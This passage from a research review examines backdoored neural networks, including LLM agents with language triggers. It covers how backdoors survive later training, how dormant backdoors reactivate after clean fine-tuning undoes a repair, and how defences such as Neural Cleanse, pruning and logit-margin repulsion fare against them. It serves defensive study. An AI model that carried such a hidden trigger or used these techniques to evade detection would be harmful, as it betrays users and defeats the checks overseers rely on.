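Only 8 of the 19 rerouted cases fit the name, in that the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time. In the other 11, the model usually recognised the trigger without carrying out either action. So although Huang and colleagues count the original attack as still detectable in 44 of the 100 cases, it still worked to some extent in only 25 of them.

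When both backdoors used the same type of trigger, such as two languages, the first one never persisted. The new action also took over in 6 of 10 rerouted cases with matching types, compared with 2 of 9 with different types. Huang and colleagues think the second backdoor overwrites a link that the two share. This is plausible, but triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase in the training examples, so the pattern may partly reflect how the team built the data.

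The model that wrote the poisoned examples also affected how durable a backdoor was. Huang and colleagues recreated five persistent backdoors with examples from a different model. All five worked perfectly at first, but the second backdoor now erased four of them, so equal ASR at the start didn't mean equal durability. Backdoors were also more durable when an attacker had installed them in groups of two to four. The later training erased only 28 of 78 of these.

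When the researchers then unlearned the second backdoor, they also removed nearly all the surviving first ones. When the unlearning used examples in which the model completed the user's task, the first backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. They examined the internals of one model and found that intermediate layers still favoured words connected with the old trigger, although the model now answered normally. That fits a dormant remnant, but they didn't test whether further training could turn it back into an attack.

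The agent results are evidence about how backdoors survive later training. They bear only indirectly on either kind of dormancy, because the attacker hadn't hidden the first backdoor and no defender had repaired it before the later training began.

### Clean fine-tuning after an honest repair

Direct evidence of accidental dormancy is scarce. Shin and Park mention that after ordinary backdoor unlearning, later fine-tuning often brought back part of the backdoor, which gave them the idea for their attack. They give no figures for this, so the claim still needs testing. Siddiqui and colleagues report figures for recovery after harmless fine-tuning in their aeroplane experiment, but it involved no trigger.

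The closest experiment on a backdoor is by Jin and colleagues, who repaired ResNet-50 encoders after the hidden backdoor had become active, then fine-tuned them again on clean images. For the repairs, they used Fine-Pruning and MIMIC, a form of distillation that uses a second encoder as a reference. The attack success rate (ASR) before these repairs was 87.05%.

| Repair | ASR after repair | ASR after further clean fine-tuning |
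|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 20.13 | 47.63 |
| MIMIC with a clean reference | 0.33 | 6.70 |
| MIMIC with a pruned reference | 2.89 | 25.06 |

In the Fine-Pruning case, pruning lowered accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%, so a defender would need to fine-tune the network further to make it useful, but the training that restored its accuracy also restored much of the backdoor. The attack success rate had been close to zero after MIMIC with a pruned reference, so the later rise was a partial reactivation. The estimate is imprecise, with a reported margin of 17.53 points either way.

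Jin and colleagues emphasise a larger rebound in ASR, to 47.49%, in encoders whose backdoor was still concealed when they applied MIMIC. ASR was already 0.01% before the repair, so the 3.80% measured afterwards wasn't a sign of success. Without the repair, fine-tuning would have raised ASR to 87.05%. MIMIC therefore reduced ASR after fine-tuning by almost half.

These repairs were genuine, but an attacker had designed the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. The results therefore show that clean training can undo a repair, but not that it would do so for an ordinary BadNets or Blended backdoor.

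There is some reason to doubt that ordinary fine-tuning usually brings a backdoor back. Several repairs consist of clean fine-tuning or end with it, and the attack success rate (ASR) is still low when they finish. More training on similar data may therefore continue the repair. A user's new task could change the weights differently, so a useful experiment would be to repair ordinary backdoors, fine-tune the networks on several new tasks and measure ASR throughout, but none of these papers reports one.

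### Defences against dormant backdoors

Defences that search for a working trigger find little while the backdoor is dormant. Neural Cleanse gave Shin and Park's concealed CIFAR-10 network an anomaly score of 0.672, slightly below the clean network's 0.778 and far below the 4.02 of an ordinary BadNets network. It also flagged none of Jin and colleagues' five concealed encoders. After fine-tuning reactivated the backdoors, it flagged one encoder, but the classes it marked as suspicious did not include the attacker's target.

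Pruning a network with a dormant backdoor gave mixed results. After Fine-Pruning and further fine-tuning, Shin and Park's backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 40% on CIFAR-10 but nearly zero on Tiny ImageNet. On Jin and colleagues' aerial scenes, pruning the concealed encoder lowered the eventual ASR only from 87.05% to 60.46%. With MARTINI, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the network against it, the ASR after clean fine-tuning was 81.50%.

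CLIP-Inspector, which also reconstructs the trigger but was designed specifically for CLIP models, did much better. It flagged all five of Jin and colleagues' backdoored CLIP models and reduced the attack success rate to 2.15%, with a clean accuracy of 95.07%.

In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the OrthoPurify group) try to train the model to score the attacker's class so far below the correct one that the trigger can't close the gap. Suppose a clean cat picture scores 8 for cat and 6 for the attacker's class, and the trigger adds 3 to the attacker's class. The attack succeeds by 9 to 8. If training first lowers the attacker's class to 4, the trigger raises it only to 7 and the attack fails.

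The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The method first estimates the attacker's class by making the network forget its normal task on a few clean pictures and checking which class it still favours. It then trains the network to keep that class's score at least 3 points below the highest other score on clean pictures of other classes. Finally, it prunes the last-layer features whose links to the suspected class changed most, and fine-tunes briefly to recover accuracy. Pruning matters because the trigger in the example still adds 3 points, and later training could narrow the gap again.

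The method lowered average ASR from 96.80% to 0.53% across nine ordinary attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and it lowered accuracy by about half a point. The researchers also tested backdoors that lie dormant until someone compresses the network by pruning it or by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. They applied each repair while the backdoor was dormant, then compressed the network and measured ASR.

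| What wakes the backdoor | No repair | Fine-Pruning | NAD | I-BAU | MNP | Logit-margin repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 99.73 | 84.00 | 1.12 | 10.24 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Quantization, distilled version | 99.58 | 8.52 | 19.70 | 10.33 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Pruning | 99.99 | 83.01 | 27.34 | 76.17 | 4.71 | 1.54 |

MNP, an earlier pruning method, came fairly close on ASR, but its average accuracy was 85.06%, compared with 89.03% for logit-margin repulsion.

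These results are strong against backdoors designed to lie dormant, but the comparison includes none that fine-tuning activates. Yang and colleagues say their method prevents reactivation during later training. Their evidence is mainly the method's own final stage, which uses a few clean pictures and keeps the pruned connections frozen at zero. A user who adapted the network to a new task would probably replace the last layer, including the pruned connections.

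Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing a model again after fine-tuning it, because the behaviours they planted appeared within a few hundred steps. They also suggest quantizing a downloaded model or adding random noise to its weights, which can expose the behaviour before the user trains the model. These checks work for behaviour that shows up on ordinary prompts, such as advertising. They would miss a backdoor that had returned but still needed an unknown trigger.
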